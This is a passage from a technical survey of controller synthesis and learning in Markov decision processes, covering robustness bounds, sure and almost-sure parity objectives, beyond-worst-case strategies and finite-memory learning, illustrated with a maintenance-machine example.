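The machine can tolerate much larger errors than the general lemma allows. For any x between 0.2 and 0.8, an error of up to 0.037 never causes a loss of more than 0.05, because the controller chooses wrongly only if x is within 0.037 of 0.75, where the two actions are almost equally good. The lemma requires an estimate about 350 times as precise, which takes far more samples because the number of samples grows with the square of the precision.

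A bound for all MDPs must allow for much larger effects, because some MDPs are very sensitive to small errors. Chatterjee's example is a random walk on a line that ends when it reaches either end. With 101 states, a start in the middle and equal chances of stepping left and right, the walk ends on the left with probability 0.5. Raising the chance of a left step by 0.001 increases that probability to about 0.55, because the small bias acts at every step. For small errors, the effect grows in proportion to the number of states, as the bound does, but the bound's constant is not the best possible. Here the bound is about 0.5, ten times the true change of 0.05.

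The factor 1/π_min is also unavoidable. Suppose a system switches between two modes, one that earns 0.6 per step and one that earns nothing, and leaves each with probability 0.001 per step. It is in each mode half the time, so its mean payoff is 0.3. If the probability of leaving the second mode is 0.002 instead, the system is in the first mode two thirds of the time, and its mean payoff is 0.4. If the switching probabilities were a hundred times smaller, an error a hundred times smaller would have the same effect.

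Attia and colleagues sharpen the analysis partly by pointing out that Solan's bound can ignore self-loops, the transitions from a state to itself. If *service* succeeds with probability 0.95, for example, an error of 0.01 is 20 percent of the failure probability but only about 1 percent of the success probability. Only the second percentage counts, because a failed attempt leaves the machine at work and is therefore a self-loop.

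They also give a formula for the exact rate at which the mean payoff changes when the model changes in a given direction. It uses a polynomial P(h, z) that equals zero when z is the best payoff after a change of size h. If the payoff is continuous at h = 0 and ∂P/∂z is not zero there, the rate of change is

−(∂P/∂h)/(∂P/∂z).

If x changes from 0.8 to 0.8 + h, the payoff z of *fast* satisfies z(1.2 − h) − (0.8 + h) = 0. At h = 0 and z = 0.667, the derivatives of the left side with respect to h and z are −1.667 and 1.2, so z changes at a rate of about 1.39 per unit of h. An error of 0.01 therefore moves the value by about 0.014, which direct calculation confirms. This estimate is far more accurate than the general bounds, but it describes only small changes around one particular model. A controller that has not yet learned anything cannot use it in place of a general bound, because the rate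 depends on the unknown x.

Attia and colleagues also show that the sensitivity of discounted payoffs can be a misleading guide to the sensitivity of the mean payoff. Suppose a controller can stay where it earns 1 per step, or give up one step's reward to move to a place that earns 1 + h per step forever. Moving improves the mean payoff for every positive h, so the best mean payoff rises at rate 1 as h increases from 0. With discounting, the lost reward outweighs the later gain when h is small enough, so the best discounted payoff rises at rate 0 at h = 0 for every λ.

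### When the support is wrong

With x = 0.7, there is a 3 percent chance that ten uses of *fast* produce no breakdown. A model built from those ten trials estimates the breakdown probability as zero, so *fast* has a payoff of 1 in the model instead of 0.538. None of the bounds above applies, because the ratio between a positive probability and zero is infinite. The end components also differ, because the largest one in the model does not include repair.

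The damage can be worse for parity. If every attempt at service has failed so far, a model based on those attempts may omit success as a possible outcome. The best mean payoff with parity then appears to be 0, as in the machine without the action *service*, and a controller that used this model would retire a machine that can earn 0.667 per step.

An invented transition causes the opposite mistake. Suppose *service* can never succeed, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. In the model, a controller that works fast and attempts service now and then satisfies parity with probability 1, but the true probability is 0. Both probabilities stay the same even if the invented one is reduced to one in a billion. Chatterjee uses a two-state example of this kind to prove that the parity probability can jump from 0 to 1. Solan had used the same chain to show that the mean payoff can jump in the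 same way.

Invented transitions can also join end components that are really separate. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that, in Markov chains, the mean payoff tends to a weighted average of the separate components' payoffs as the probabilities of these transitions shrink. In the two-mode system above, the payoff stays at 0.4 however small the switching probabilities are, as long as one is twice the other. If both are exactly zero, the system stays in its initial mode and its payoff is either 0.6 or 0.

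A missing self-loop is a special case. Suppose the model assumes that service always succeeds, but service sometimes fails and leaves the machine at work. The model still has the correct end components and gives the correct answer for almost-sure parity. But its answer for sure parity can be wrong, because it lacks the run on which every attempt fails.

Chatterjee considers it realistic to assume that the model has the right support, because engineers usually know which variables an action can change even if they do not know the probabilities. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses the same condition, under the name Constant-Support Assumption, to optimise for the worst case over a set of models. The assumption fails if the system can have a rare breakdown that the model omits.

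Given a lower bound π_min on the nonzero transition probabilities, a controller can use data to check which transitions exist. If it estimates each probability by the observed frequency, a transition that does not exist has an estimate of zero, because it never occurs. A transition that does exist has probability at least π_min, so its estimate is positive whenever the error is smaller than π_min. If all errors are below π_min, the transitions with positive estimates are therefore exactly the real ones. For estimates that can give impossible transitions a small positive value, errors below π_min/2 are enough, because the controller can discard every estimate under π_min/2.

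The 2018 lemma requires errors at least 24|Q| times smaller than π_min, so observed frequencies that are precise enough for the payoff also give the right support. Every real transition has then occurred at least once, and the controller has seen every reward.

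## From 2014: requirements that must hold on every run

In the maintenance machine, trying *service* until it works satisfies parity with probability 1 but not on every run, because *service* could fail every time and the controller would keep trying forever. Retiring the machine at once satisfies parity on every run but earns nothing. Since 2014, researchers have worked out when a controller can satisfy parity on every run and still earn nearly as much as one that keeps trying *service*.

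### Reading the graph as a game

We can check whether a controller can satisfy parity on every run by replacing chance with an opponent. Whenever the controller plays an action, the opponent picks the next state from the action's possible outcomes. The controller wins if the run satisfies parity whatever the opponent picks. This is a parity game, and it depends only on the support, because the opponent can pick an unlikely outcome as freely as a likely one. From each state, one of the two players has a winning strategy that needs no memory.

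In the machine's game, the controller wins from all four states because it can always retire the machine. If the owner removes *rest*, the opponent wins from work, repair and service by making every *service* attempt fail. In the MDP on the same graph, the controller can still satisfy parity with probability 1 and earn 0.667 per step (for x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, as in the rest of this section).

Parity games are in NP ∩ coNP, which means that yes and no answers both have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Doyen and Guha note in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) that quasi-polynomial algorithms exist, but no polynomial one is known. Every problem below that requires parity on every run includes parity games as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

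Treating chance as an opponent for the payoff as well would be too pessimistic, because the opponent would refuse every service and force the controller to retire the machine, which gives a payoff of 0. The approach that follows uses the game for the requirement and the MDP for the payoff.

### A minimum for every run and a good average

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, which appeared at a conference in 2014, named this approach beyond worst-case synthesis. In their version, both requirements concern the payoff. Given two numbers μ and ν, the task is to find a finite-memory strategy with two properties:

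- Every run in the game has a mean payoff above μ.
- The expected mean payoff in the MDP is above ν.

They introduce the idea with the example of a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and wants a short journey on average. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can push it over an hour. The bicycle takes 45 minutes. It is better to try the train first and, if it is delayed three times in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This plan takes at most 58 minutes and averages about 37.

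For mean payoff, the fallback can be temporary. Suppose, ignoring parity, that every run of the machine must average more than 0.5. Working fast has the best expected payoff, but on some runs the machine breaks down every time and earns nothing. Working slowly earns 0.6 per step on every run. The controller can work fast for 100 steps and add up the rewards. If the total is 50 or less, it works slowly for 501 steps before starting the next round. In the worst case the fast steps earn nothing, and the round earns 300.6 in 601 steps, just over 0.5 per step. Slow work is needed in only about 0.5 percent of rounds, so the expected mean payoff is about 0.665.

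Longer fast stretches bring the expectation closer to 0.667. The slow stretch must be about five times as long as the fast one, but the probability of needing it falls exponentially as the fast stretch gets longer. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the same trade-off works in any end component where the controller can keep the mean payoff above μ against the opponent. In a larger MDP, the controller first tries to reach the best such components. If it has not reached one within a long, fixed time, it switches permanently to a strategy that is safe in the worst case.

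The game may also contain transitions that have probability zero in the probabilistic model. If one of these occurs, the controller again switches to the worst-case strategy. The minimum is therefore still guaranteed if the model wrongly rules out a transition, but the expectation may not be. The whole problem is in NP ∩ coNP, like the worst-case problem alone.

### The best payoff when every run must satisfy parity

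A controller can make up for a low average by earning more later, but not for an odd priority. If the fallback visits an odd priority and the controller uses the fallback infinitely often, the run may violate parity however well the controller plays in between. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) was the first paper to combine parity on every run with the best expected mean payoff. It minimises costs, which is equivalent to maximising rewards.

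Their strategy works in rounds and may eventually give up. For the machine, a simplified version of round i is:

1. Work fast for i² steps.
2. Attempt *service* at most i + 10 times.
3. If an attempt succeeds, start round i + 1. If all attempts fail, retire the machine for good.

Every run satisfies parity, because it either contains infinitely many services or ends with the machine idle forever. If the bolt has rusted solid, the controller stops trying after i + 10 attempts.

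The probability of giving up in round i is at most 1/2ⁱ⁺¹⁰. Over all rounds these bounds add up to 1/1,024, so the controller keeps the machine running forever with probability at least 99.9 percent. On those runs the share of time spent on service tends to zero, since i² grows faster than i + 10, and the mean payoff is 0.667 with probability 1. The expected mean payoff is therefore at least 0.666. Replacing 10 with a large enough number brings the expected mean payoff arbitrarily close to 0.667.

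No strategy reaches 0.667. If every attempt at service fails, the controller must eventually retire the machine for good. This happens after a finite history, which has positive probability. The payoff is therefore zero with positive probability and at most 0.667 otherwise, so the expected payoff is below 0.667.

For a general MDP, Almagor and colleagues first solve the parity game and remove every state from which the controller cannot win it, so every remaining state has a fallback. The rest of the algorithm is the same as for almost-sure parity. It computes the least upper bound on what a controller can earn while satisfying parity on every run. A sure guarantee therefore lowers this bound only through the states removed at the start. Removing them can reduce it substantially, as when the owner removes *rest* and the controller can no longer win from work.

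Only the parity game may take more than polynomial time, so the whole problem is in NP ∩ coNP.

### Why a finite memory may earn nothing

A fixed counter was enough for a near-optimal payoff when parity had to hold only almost surely, but if parity must hold on every run, any finite-memory controller of the machine has a mean payoff of zero.

This is because such a controller has finitely many combinations of memory value and machine state. If it could go long enough without servicing or retiring the machine, some combination would repeat. The run could then repeat the same loop forever, violating parity. So the controller must retire the machine after at most some fixed number N of failures in a row. However large N is, a streak of N failures eventually occurs with probability 1, and every later step earns zero.

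| Parity must hold | Finite memory | Infinite memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1 | arbitrarily close to 0.667 | exactly 0.667 |
| on every run | 0 | arbitrarily close to 0.667 |

The zero in the table is partly due to the mean-payoff criterion. If the controller works for 1,000 steps per round and gives up after 20 failures in a row, it retires the machine after about a billion steps on average. At one step per minute, that is about 2,000 years of nearly optimal work, but the mean payoff is still 0.

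Almagor and colleagues identify the components in which finite memory is enough and name them super-good. In the convention used here, a good end component is super-good if, from each of its states, some finite-memory strategy stays in the component and does two things:

- With probability 1, it reaches an even priority smaller than every odd priority in the component.
- On every run that does not reach such a priority, it satisfies parity anyway.

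The machine as a whole fails this test because a controller that tries for service forever violates the second condition, and one that eventually gives up violates the first. Idle by itself passes because it contains no odd priority, but its payoff is 0.

The whole component becomes super-good if the controller can also call a technician while the machine is idle. Each call leads to service with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the machine idle. This works because the machine stays idle forever if every call fails, and that satisfies parity. The controller can now work fast for K steps, rest, and call until the technician comes. With a finite counter, it earns about 0.667K/(K + 4) per step, or 0.664 for K = 1,000, and every run satisfies parity.

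Deciding whether a component is super-good requires solving another game, in which the controller must satisfy parity and visit certain states infinitely often. The best payoff for finite-memory controllers is therefore also computable in NP ∩ coNP.

Almagor and colleagues study how to build a controller that reads its sensors as rarely as possible, an engineering problem in which the difference between finite and infinite memory also appears. In one example, a controller has one output and one random input signal, and each step on which it reads the signal counts as 1. It may keep its output on forever, but only if the signal occurs infinitely often. If it ever switches the output off, it must copy the signal exactly from then on, which requires reading it at every step.

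A finite-memory controller must switch off after some bounded streak without the signal. Such a streak occurs with probability 1, so the long-run cost is 1 per step. An infinite-memory controller can read the signal for 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second, and so on, and ignore it for exponentially longer stretches in between. It switches off only if the signal is absent throughout a reading period. If the signal is on half the time, the probability that the controller ever switches off is about 0.001, which is also the expected long-run cost.

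### Two parity objectives

In their 2017 paper, Berthon and colleagues replace the payoff with a second parity objective. The controller must satisfy the first objective on every run and the second with probability 1, or with probability at least (or greater than) a given threshold c.

Suppose the machine cannot be retired, but the controller has an expensive action, *overhaul*, that always succeeds and counts as a service. The first objective is to service the machine infinitely often, and the second is to use *overhaul* only finitely often. In round i, the controller attempts an ordinary service up to i times and overhauls the machine if they all fail. Every round ends with a service, so every run satisfies the first objective. The probability of an overhaul in round i is 1/2ⁱ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the second objective holds with probability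 1.

A finite-memory controller would have to overhaul after a bounded number of failures in a row. Streaks of that length occur infinitely often with probability 1, so the controller would satisfy the second objective with probability 0.

The original machine has no overhaul, and the fallback is to retire. Suppose the second objective is to return to work infinitely often. The controller can achieve this with probability 0.999 or 0.999999 by trying for longer before it retires, but not with probability 1, for the same reason that it could not earn exactly 0.667.

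Berthon and colleagues distinguish these cases by two kinds of end component. In both kinds, a strategy that stays inside must be able to satisfy both objectives with probability 1. The components differ in the fallback:

- In a *very-good* component, the controller can satisfy the first objective on every run, but may have to leave the component to do so. It can satisfy the second objective with any probability below 1.
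- In an *ultra-good* component, the controller can stay inside, satisfy the first objective on every run, and reach with probability 1 an even priority that outranks all odd ones. It can therefore return from its fallback and try again, and it can satisfy the second objective with probability 1.

The machine with *overhaul* is ultra-good, and the original machine is only very good.

These definitions reduce the problem to reaching a set of states. If the task requires a probability above c, the controller must be able to reach very-good components with probability above c. If the task requires at least c and the highest achievable probability is exactly c, only ultra-good components suffice.

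Reaching a set of states while satisfying parity on every run needs only finite memory. For example, the controller of the original machine can reach service with probability above 99.9 percent by making up to ten attempts and retiring the machine if they all fail. Infinite memory is needed only inside the components. Berthon and colleagues place all variants of the problem in NP ∩ coNP, so adding the second objective does not raise the known complexity above that of a parity game.

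### Several targets at once

The difference between "more than c" and "at least c" has a larger effect when there is more than one probabilistic goal. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) combines parity on every run with several targets, each of which the controller must reach with the probability required for that target. The targets are sinks, states that the system never leaves.

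Their example is a game show with two prizes, a bike and a surfboard. The contestant chooses one of two pairs of dice and then rolls either die from that pair:

| Pair | Die | Repeat | Both prizes | Bike only | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | red | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | green | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After a "repeat", the contestant rolls again with either die. The show is live, so the contestant must not roll forever, and this rule must hold on every run.

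Without the rule, a contestant who keeps rolling the red die of pair 1 wins the bike with probability 1 and the board with probability 1/3. With pair 2, the probabilities are reversed. Either way, the expected number of prizes is 4/3, the highest possible.

With the rule, the contestant must switch to the green die after some number of repeats. In pair 2 this does not lower the average number of prizes, because the green die also gives 4/3 prizes on average. Rolling red once and then green if necessary wins the bike with probability exactly 1/2 and the board with probability exactly 5/6. In pair 1 the green die gives only one prize, so any plan that may end with it averages less than 4/3. The contestant therefore cannot win the bike with probability at least 5/6 and the board with probability at least 1/2, but can achieve any pair of slightly lower probabilities.

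For strict thresholds ("more than"), the contestant can follow a good plan for long enough and then fall back, and the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. The same holds if the contestant ranks the targets and maximises their probabilities in that order. For "at least", the algorithm must work out which combinations on the boundary are still achievable under the sure requirement. The 2024 method takes exponential time to do this because it computes the boundary exactly. Finite memory is enough in all three versions.

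### Chance and an opponent together

Some environments contain a real opponent as well as chance. For example, a rival department might decide when the machine may stop for service, while whether the service succeeds is random. *Stochastic games* model this with three kinds of state: those where the controller chooses the next step, those where the opponent chooses it, and those where it is random.

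*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) shows that deciding whether a player can satisfy one parity objective on every run and another with probability 1 is coNP-complete in stochastic parity games, with finite or infinite memory. For MDPs, which have no separate opponent, the finite-memory version is in NP ∩ coNP.

The coNP result relies on the opponent needing no memory. One can therefore try each of the opponent's memoryless strategies and solve the resulting MDP. This is slow even for small games, since an opponent with two choices in each of 20 states has about a million such strategies. It also determines only whether the controller has a winning strategy, without constructing one.

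Doyen and Guha filled both gaps in January 2026. Their algorithm is recursive, like Zielonka's classic algorithm for parity games. It repeatedly sets aside the states with the most important priority, solves the smaller game that remains, and uses the result to decide who wins in the larger one. The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it does not have to enumerate the opponent's strategies.

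It also provides a way to construct the controller's strategy. The earlier method for MDPs depended on end components, which have no counterpart in games with an opponent. Doyen and Guha's controller watches for bad streaks instead. When the smallest priority of the sure objective is even, the strategy works as follows:

1. Play a strategy that satisfies both objectives with probability 1.
2. Watch for a streak in which some odd priority of the sure objective occurs N times without a smaller one in between.
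3. After such a streak, force a visit to the smallest priority wherever that is possible. Elsewhere, play the strategy that the recursion has found for the smaller game, which satisfies the sure objective even if the run stays there forever.
4. After a visit to the smallest priority, return to step 1.

The controller keeps increasing N so that the probability of a bad streak in phase i is at most 1/2ⁱ. Therefore, with probability 1, it uses the fallback only finitely often and satisfies the second objective.

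The problem is coNP-complete in general, but it is in NP ∩ coNP if one of the two objectives has a fixed number of priorities, and it takes polynomial time if both do. The controller needs no memory if the sure objective is only to visit certain states finitely often. Finite memory is enough if the second objective is only to visit certain states infinitely often. In the *overhaul* example, these two types of objective are swapped, and the controller needs infinite memory. Doyen and Guha leave open how to solve such games when the second objective must hold with a given probability below 1.

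Whether a strategy can satisfy one parity objective surely and another almost surely depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. The strategy's round lengths also depend on how likely success is, but knowing the minimum transition probability is enough to choose them. A controller that knows this minimum but not the exact probabilities can therefore use the strategy as a fallback, as Křetínský and colleagues do in their 2018 learning strategy for sure parity.

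## 2018 to 2020: learning the best mean payoff in one end component

In their 2018 paper, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin first solve a simpler problem without parity. The unknown MDP is a single end component, like the maintenance machine, and the controller only needs to achieve a near-optimal mean payoff. Exploration therefore does no lasting harm, but the controller must still decide how long to learn and how to handle misleading data.

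### Random exploration

The 2018 strategies collect data by choosing uniformly at random among the available actions. The controller counts how often each action leads to each next state and uses these frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the frequencies can be. In N independent trials, the observed frequency of an outcome differs from its probability by e or more with probability at most

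2 exp(−2Ne²).

All the estimates must be accurate at the same time. There are at most |Q|²|A| transitions, where |A| is the number of actions. If each estimate fails with probability at most γ/(2|Q|²|A|), then all of them are accurate with probability at least 1 − γ/2. Each pair of a state and an action therefore needs

N = ln(4|Q|²|A|/γ)/(2e²)

samples. The machine has |Q| = 4 and |A| = 4. For π_min = 0.2 and a permitted loss of ε = 0.05, the robustness lemma requires an accuracy of e ≈ 0.000104. With γ = 0.05, N is about 390 million.

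The other half of γ covers the possibility that the exploration does not produce enough samples. To bound this risk, the proof divides the exploration into episodes of |Q| steps. In an end component, a shortest path from one state to another has at most |Q| − 1 steps, which leaves one step to play the desired action. At each step, the controller picks the right action with probability at least 1/|A|, and chance then picks the right next state with probability at least π_min. An episode therefore samples any given pair with probability at least

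(π_min/|A|)^|Q|.

For the machine this is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Collecting 390 million samples of every pair then takes about 6.3 × 10¹³ episodes, plus about 4 percent more to allow for bad luck. At one step per minute, the learning phase would last about 500 million years.

### Why the bound is so large

About 740 uses of *fast* are enough to distinguish x = 0.8 from x = 0.75 with 95 percent confidence, because the observed frequency is then within 0.05 of x with that probability. The general bound is about 530,000 times as large. Most of this factor comes from the robustness lemma, which requires an accuracy of 0.000104 instead of 0.05. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision, so estimates that are 480 times as precise need 230,400 times as many samples. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from requiring all the estimates to be accurate at the same time.

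A controller for this machine would not always need to identify the better action. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, it could tolerate an error of 0.037, and about 1,350 trials give that accuracy with 95 percent confidence.

The number of episodes is also very conservative. With x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, random exploration plays each of the four actions at work about once every seven steps. It would collect 390 million samples of each in about 2.6 billion steps, roughly 1/100,000 of the steps the bound allows.

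In other MDPs, random exploration does take exponentially long. Suppose an MDP has 20 states in a row with four actions in each, where one action moves to the next state and the other three return to the start. Random exploration takes about 3.7 × 10¹¹ steps on average to reach the last state, but a controller that knows the transition graph can reach it in 19. If the action that moves forward succeeded only one time in five and otherwise returned to the start, even the best controller would need about 2.4 × 10¹³ steps on average. The factor |A|^|Q| in the bound therefore comes from exploring at random, and the factor 1/π_min^|Q| comes from environments that are hard to cross under any strategy.

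*Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) bounds the exploration time using quantities specific to the environment. The bound applies to one long run under a fixed strategy that gives every action positive probability. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the time to collect M samples from every state is the time the run takes to visit all states, plus M divided by the long-run frequency of the rarest state. This time is short for the machine but enormous for the row of 20 states, where random exploration hardly ever reaches the end.

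Directed exploration can avoid that problem. *Finding Good Policies in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes Without Prior Knowledge* (Tuynman et al., 2024) gives an online method that needs on the order of |Q||A|D²/ε² samples. The diameter D is the expected number of steps that the best strategy takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. In the row of 20 states, D is 19, so for ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 12 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

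The accuracy requirement can also be relaxed. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analyse the same basic method of estimating the model and then solving it, but assume a simulator that can sample any state-action pair on request. They prove that the total number of samples needed is at most a constant times

|Q||A|D · ln(|Q||A|/γ)/ε².

In the machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the longest trip is from idle or service to repair, so D is 6. The formula gives a total of about 220,000 samples, whereas the 2018 analysis requires 390 million for each of 16 pairs, or 6.3 billion in total. Even with a constant of 1,369, as in their theorem for discounted rewards, the formula would give only about 300 million. They also prove that, for MDPs of a given diameter, no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. The excess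 samples therefore come more from the 2018 analysis than from the method of estimating and solving.

However, the diameter D depends on the unknown probabilities. A controller that must fix the length of its learning phase in advance from |Q|, |A| and π_min alone has to allow for environments in which D is exponential in |Q|.

### Learning once

The simpler of the two 2018 strategies explores for the computed number of steps, solves the estimated model and then plays the resulting memoryless strategy forever. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimates are accurate enough for the robustness lemma to apply, so the expected mean payoff is within ε of the best.

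A strategy with a high expected mean payoff could still produce some runs with a low one. The controller therefore chooses an optimal strategy that is unichain, meaning that it turns the model into a Markov chain with only one set of states in which a run can settle. An end component always has such a strategy. By the ergodic theorem, almost every run then has the same mean payoff, so the controller can fail only if the data from the learning phase are misleading.

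This strategy needs only finite memory. The counters have a fixed maximum, and after the learning phase the controller only has to remember which memoryless strategy to play. The machine has eight deterministic ones, since there are four choices at work and two at idle. But the rewards can be any rational numbers between 0 and 1, so infinitely many histories are possible. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin therefore round the observed rewards, which works because the robustness lemma allows for small reward errors.

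This strategy never corrects a mistake. If x is 0.9 but *fast* fails unusually often during the learning phase, the controller plays *slow* forever and loses 0.22 per step. A longer learning phase makes this less likely but not impossible.

### Learning forever

A controller with infinite memory can keep learning and reach the exact optimal mean payoff with probability 1. The other 2018 strategy does this by alternating ever-longer phases of exploration and exploitation. After each exploration phase, it estimates the model from all the exploration data so far and plays an optimal strategy for that model.

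In a simplified version for the machine, the controller begins episode i by testing *fast* i times. It then plays whichever of *fast* and *slow* looks better for i² visits to work. After 50 episodes it has tested *fast* 1,275 times. If x is 0.8, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its estimate is off by 0.05 or more to about 0.3 percent. After 100 episodes the limit is about 2 in 100 billion.

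The sum of these probabilities over all episodes is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the controller makes only finitely many wrong choices, with probability 1. The same holds for every x other than 0.75, and at 0.75 both choices are right. The tests take up a shrinking share of the time, because their total number grows like i² while the total exploitation time grows like i³. So the mean payoff is exactly the larger of 0.6 and x/(2 − x).

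For a general end component, the 2018 paper computes suitable phase lengths from |Q|, |A| and π_min. Exploration phase i must be long enough to make the model accurate, with an error and a failure probability that both shrink like 1/2ⁱ. As in the construction for known probabilities, the exploitation phase that follows must be long enough that neither the entire past nor the first part of the next episode, which now includes exploration, has much effect on the overall average. For example, suppose the best payoff is 0.667, the earlier steps earned nothing, and the exploitation phase averages within 0.005 of the best. To bring the overall average within 0.01 of the best, that phase must be about 131 times as long as the entire past.

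With these lengths, the probability that the running average falls more than 1/2ⁱ below the best mean payoff at any time during episode i is at most 1/2ⁱ. By Borel–Cantelli again, this happens in only finitely many episodes with probability 1. The lengths have to control the average at every step of an episode because the mean payoff is the lower limit of the running averages.

### The claim about finite memory, and its correction

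Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin also claimed that a finite-memory strategy cannot improve on the guarantee of learning once. According to their proposition, there is an end component in which every finite-memory strategy has both of these shortcomings:

- For some probabilities and rewards, it falls more than ε short of the best with positive probability.
- For some probabilities and rewards, it misses the exact optimum with probability at least γ.

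They argued that a finite memory can only hold an imprecise model, which may be badly wrong. This is true of any single model, but the controller does not have to rely on one model forever.

Křetínský, Michel and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward*, prove the opposite of the first point. Křetínský and Pérez co-wrote both papers, and the 2020 paper states that the earlier one "falsely claims this is impossible". The new strategy explores and exploits in phases of fixed length, then erases everything it has learned and starts again, which the paper calls forgetfulness.

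The machine shows why it works. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the controller already knows the rewards and repeats this cycle:

1. Play *fast* 1,000 times and count the successes.
2. If there are more than 750, play *fast* for the next 100,000 steps. Otherwise play *slow*.
3. Erase the count.

Every cycle repeats the same random experiment, apart from a possible leftover repair step. By the law of large numbers, almost every run has a mean payoff equal to the expected reward of a cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle.

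Testing takes at most 2,000 steps per cycle, or about 2 percent of the time, and lowers the average payoff per step by at most 0.012. Wrong choices cause the rest of the loss. If x differs from 0.75 by g, the controller chooses wrongly with probability at most exp(−2,000g²), and a wrong choice lowers the payoff by at most 1.6g per step. The product of these two bounds never exceeds 0.016, because a wrong choice is likely only when g is small. The total loss is therefore below 0.03 for every x between 0 and 1, with probability 1.

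With x = 0.8, a controller that ran the same test only once would choose *slow* with probability at most 0.7 percent. If it did, it would lose 0.067 per step forever. The forgetful controller makes this mistake in at most 0.7 percent of its cycles, so it is certain to lose something, but less than 0.0005 per step on average.

In the general proof, the phases are long enough that the expected average reward of a cycle is within ε of the best, whatever state the cycle starts in. All cycles have the same length, so the average over the whole run is the average of the cycle averages. The supplementary material to the 2020 paper then treats the MDP and the controller's finite memory together as one finite Markov chain. By the ergodic theorem, the long-run average on almost every run equals its expected value, which is within ε of the best.

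The exploitation phase must be long enough to make up for both the exploration and the settling time of an unknown Markov chain. In that proof, the remaining exploitation must fill all but a fraction ε/4 of the cycle. The printed formulas for this step contain two evident misprints, which do not affect the argument. For the machine with ε = 0.05, the proof's constants give cycles of about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, while the hand-built version has cycles of about 100,000.

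A much older result also contradicts the 2018 reasoning. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, study a player with two coins, one of which lands heads more often. The player does not know which coin is better, has a memory with m possible values, and wants to toss the better coin as large a share of the time as possible. If the coins land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, this share can come arbitrarily close to

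2^(m−1)/(2^(m−1) + 1),

which is 94 percent for m = 5 and 99.8 percent for m = 10, but cannot exceed it.

Their memory values are arranged in a line. At one end the player tosses coin A, except for a tiny probability δ of testing coin B. At the other end the coins' roles are swapped, and in between the player tosses each with equal probability. Only the most informative outcomes move the memory, one step at a time. Testing the other coin allows the memory to leave an end. If δ is zero, the memory can get stuck at the wrong end, and Cover and Hellman note that performance becomes far worse. The learn-once strategy has the same defect. If δ is positive, the memory keeps moving among all its values, so the long-run shares hold on almost every run.

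For coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, even 500 memory values guarantee only about 73 percent. But tossing the worse coin lowers the average payoff per toss by only 0.001, so a player who accepts a small loss does not need to identify the better coin.

### What finite memory still cannot do

The other half of the 2018 lower bound, that finite memory cannot guarantee the exact optimum, holds in a weaker form. The 2020 paper proves that for every finite-memory strategy there is an environment in which the strategy misses the exact optimum with positive probability. The proof uses a small example with two actions, but it also works for the actions *slow* and *fast* in the machine. Suppose the controller's memory has n possible values. There are two cases.

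In one case, after some history, the controller plays *slow* with certainty at n + 1 consecutive visits to work. Some memory value must then occur at two of these visits. Nothing random happens between them, so the controller repeats the same loop and plays *slow* forever. This history has positive probability for every x strictly between 0 and 1, including x = 0.9, where *slow* is the wrong choice.

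In the other case, every n + 1 consecutive visits to work include one at which the controller has a positive probability of playing something other than *slow*. The controller has finitely many memory values, so these probabilities have a positive lower bound. In the long run it therefore spends a positive share of its time on other actions. If x is 0.5, those actions all earn less than *slow*, so the controller's mean payoff is below 0.6 with probability 1.

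According to the stronger 2018 proposition, the probability of missing the optimum could be at least γ for any γ between 0 and 1. This cannot be right for γ close to 1, because a controller that tosses a fair coin once and then plays either *slow* forever or *fast* forever is exactly optimal with probability at least 1/2 for every x. In a general MDP, picking one of the finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies at random gives a similar guarantee.

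For the machine, 1/2 is also the most that finite memory can guarantee. If x is just below 0.75, an exactly optimal run must settle on *slow*, and if x is just above, it must settle on *fast*. With finite memory, the probabilities of settling on *slow* and on *fast* change continuously with x, because the support stays the same. If the first stayed above some number greater than 1/2 just below 0.75, and the second did so just above, they would add up to more than 1 at 0.75, which is impossible.

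The same limit affects regret, a common measure of learning performance. Regret is the expected amount by which the total reward after T steps falls short of T times the best mean payoff. For any finite-memory strategy, there is an environment in which regret grows at least in proportion to T. Křetínský, Michel and colleagues therefore consider regret the wrong criterion for such strategies and ask instead for a mean payoff within ε of the best. Learning algorithms such as R-MAX and UCRL2 keep updating their statistics forever, so they need infinite memory in the sense used here.

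The unbounded part of the memory can be just a clock. Cover and Hellman report Cover's earlier result that four memory values are enough to toss the better of the two coins 100 percent of the time in the long run, if the rule may also depend on the number of tosses so far. With the clock, the player can test the worse coin less and less often without ever stopping.

### Short phases in practice

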